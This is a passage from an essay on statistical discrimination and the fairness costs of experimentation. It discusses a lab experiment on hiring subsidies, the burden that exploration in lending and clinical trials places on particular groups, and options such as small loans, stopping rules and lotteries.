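*Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021) gives reason for caution. In this experiment, volunteers played firms or workers, and each worker was labelled green or purple. The worker decided whether to invest in a skill while a firm decided whether to hire them, and neither saw the other's choice. A firm earned 1,600 by hiring a worker who had invested, 400 by hiring one who hadn't and 1,200 by hiring nobody. It could therefore expect to gain from hiring only if it believed the worker was more than two-thirds likely to have invested.

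The experiment had four stages. In the first, investing cost purple workers more, and firms learned to avoid them. The researchers then made the costs equal, but in almost all sessions firms kept hiring purple workers less often, and purple workers kept investing less. In the third stage, firms received a subsidy for hiring purple workers, and the difference nearly disappeared. When the subsidy ended, discrimination returned to its earlier level. Even a subsidy large enough to make hiring profitable whatever the worker did had no lasting effect. Doubling the length of the policy helped somewhat, but a significant gap remained.

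The researchers also asked firms how likely they thought workers were to invest. The answers changed little when the subsidy began or ended, which explains the relapse. For example, a subsidy of 400 would lower the chance of investment required for hiring from two thirds to one third. A firm that believed half of purple workers invested would hire them while the subsidy lasted and stop when it ended.

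This doesn't refute Komiyama and Noda, because workers in their model have the same skills whether or not anyone hires them. In the laboratory game, purple workers were right to stop investing once they expected firms to stop hiring them. An automated lender can also update its estimates more reliably than a volunteer, provided its engineers don't give old records too much weight. But the experiment is a good argument for ending support when beliefs have changed, including the workers' beliefs if investment depends on expectations, rather than on a preset date.

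### Who bears the risk

The losses described so far fall on firms and governments, but customers and patients can bear them too. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on current ones. Regret is calculated from everyone's combined rewards, so it doesn't separate the loss to a patient who gets a worse drug in a trial from the gain to later patients.

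The burden of exploration can also fall mostly on one group. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) cites a result in which a minority's share of the burden rises when a majority joins the same system, even though the system learns faster overall. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) propose dividing the burden by a rule from bargaining theory that maximizes the product of the groups' gains. Under this rule, gains of 6 and 4 are better than gains of 10 and 1, although their total is smaller. They tested the approach on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for patients of different races and ages, and found policies that divided the burden fairly with little loss of overall performance.

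Whether to run the experiment also depends on how much it harms borrowers, even if that harm is divided fairly between groups. In the 200-loan trial, about 30 borrowers would default if group B repays 85% of the time, and about 60 if it repays 70%. A default can leave a borrower with debts, a damaged credit record and calls from collectors. Three measures can reduce the harm, but each has limits.

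Smaller loans limit how much the lender and the borrower can lose. In the Nigerian trial, first loans were capped at about $36, and automatic approval improved the well-being of low scorers. But someone who repays $36 may not be able to repay $3,600, so small loans may leave the lender's belief about large ones untested.

Loan guarantees protect the lender but leave the borrower in debt, unless the guarantor also cancels the debt. They can also increase the harm to borrowers, because a lender with little to lose has less reason to check whether people can afford their loans.

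Stopping rules work badly when results are slow to arrive. A lender that makes 50 trial loans a month and waits a year to see who defaults will have made 600 loans before it can judge the first month's. If the true repayment rate is 70%, the lender loses 7,500 by then, ten times what it would lose if results were immediate, and about 180 borrowers default. It could instead make the loans in small batches and wait for each to finish, but four batches would take four years.

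Others object to choosing people by lottery because it treats two identical applicants differently. If the lender would otherwise refuse both, neither loses a loan because of the lottery, and one gets a loan. This reply fails when money or places are limited, because approving one person then means refusing another, as when the Rooney Rule gives a minority candidate the interview place that would have gone to the second-best majority candidate. Lenders with both strict and lenient loan examiners already run an accidental lottery without telling anyone, since an applicant's result can depend on which examiner they get.

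Upper confidence bounds can also violate a standard of fairness described in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022), under which a worse option never has a higher chance of selection than a better one. They can rank a little-known applicant above a better one whom the lender understands well. If the bonus for uncertainty depends on race or gender, it may also conflict with American lending law, which forbids models to use either. A lottery among all rejected applicants avoids this, but costs more. If group B makes up a tenth of those applicants, the lender must make about 2,000 loans to learn about 200 borrowers from that group.

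The case for exploration is weakest when a mistake is irreversible. If a court releases a dangerous defendant to test its predictions and the defendant injures someone, better predictions later won't help the victim. Under a stopping rule, the court would end the test only after the harm, and a guarantee could provide compensation but not undo the injury. Courts can still compare outcomes under strict and lenient judges. They can also test a safer action, such as release with an ankle monitor, but the results only show how people behave while wearing one.
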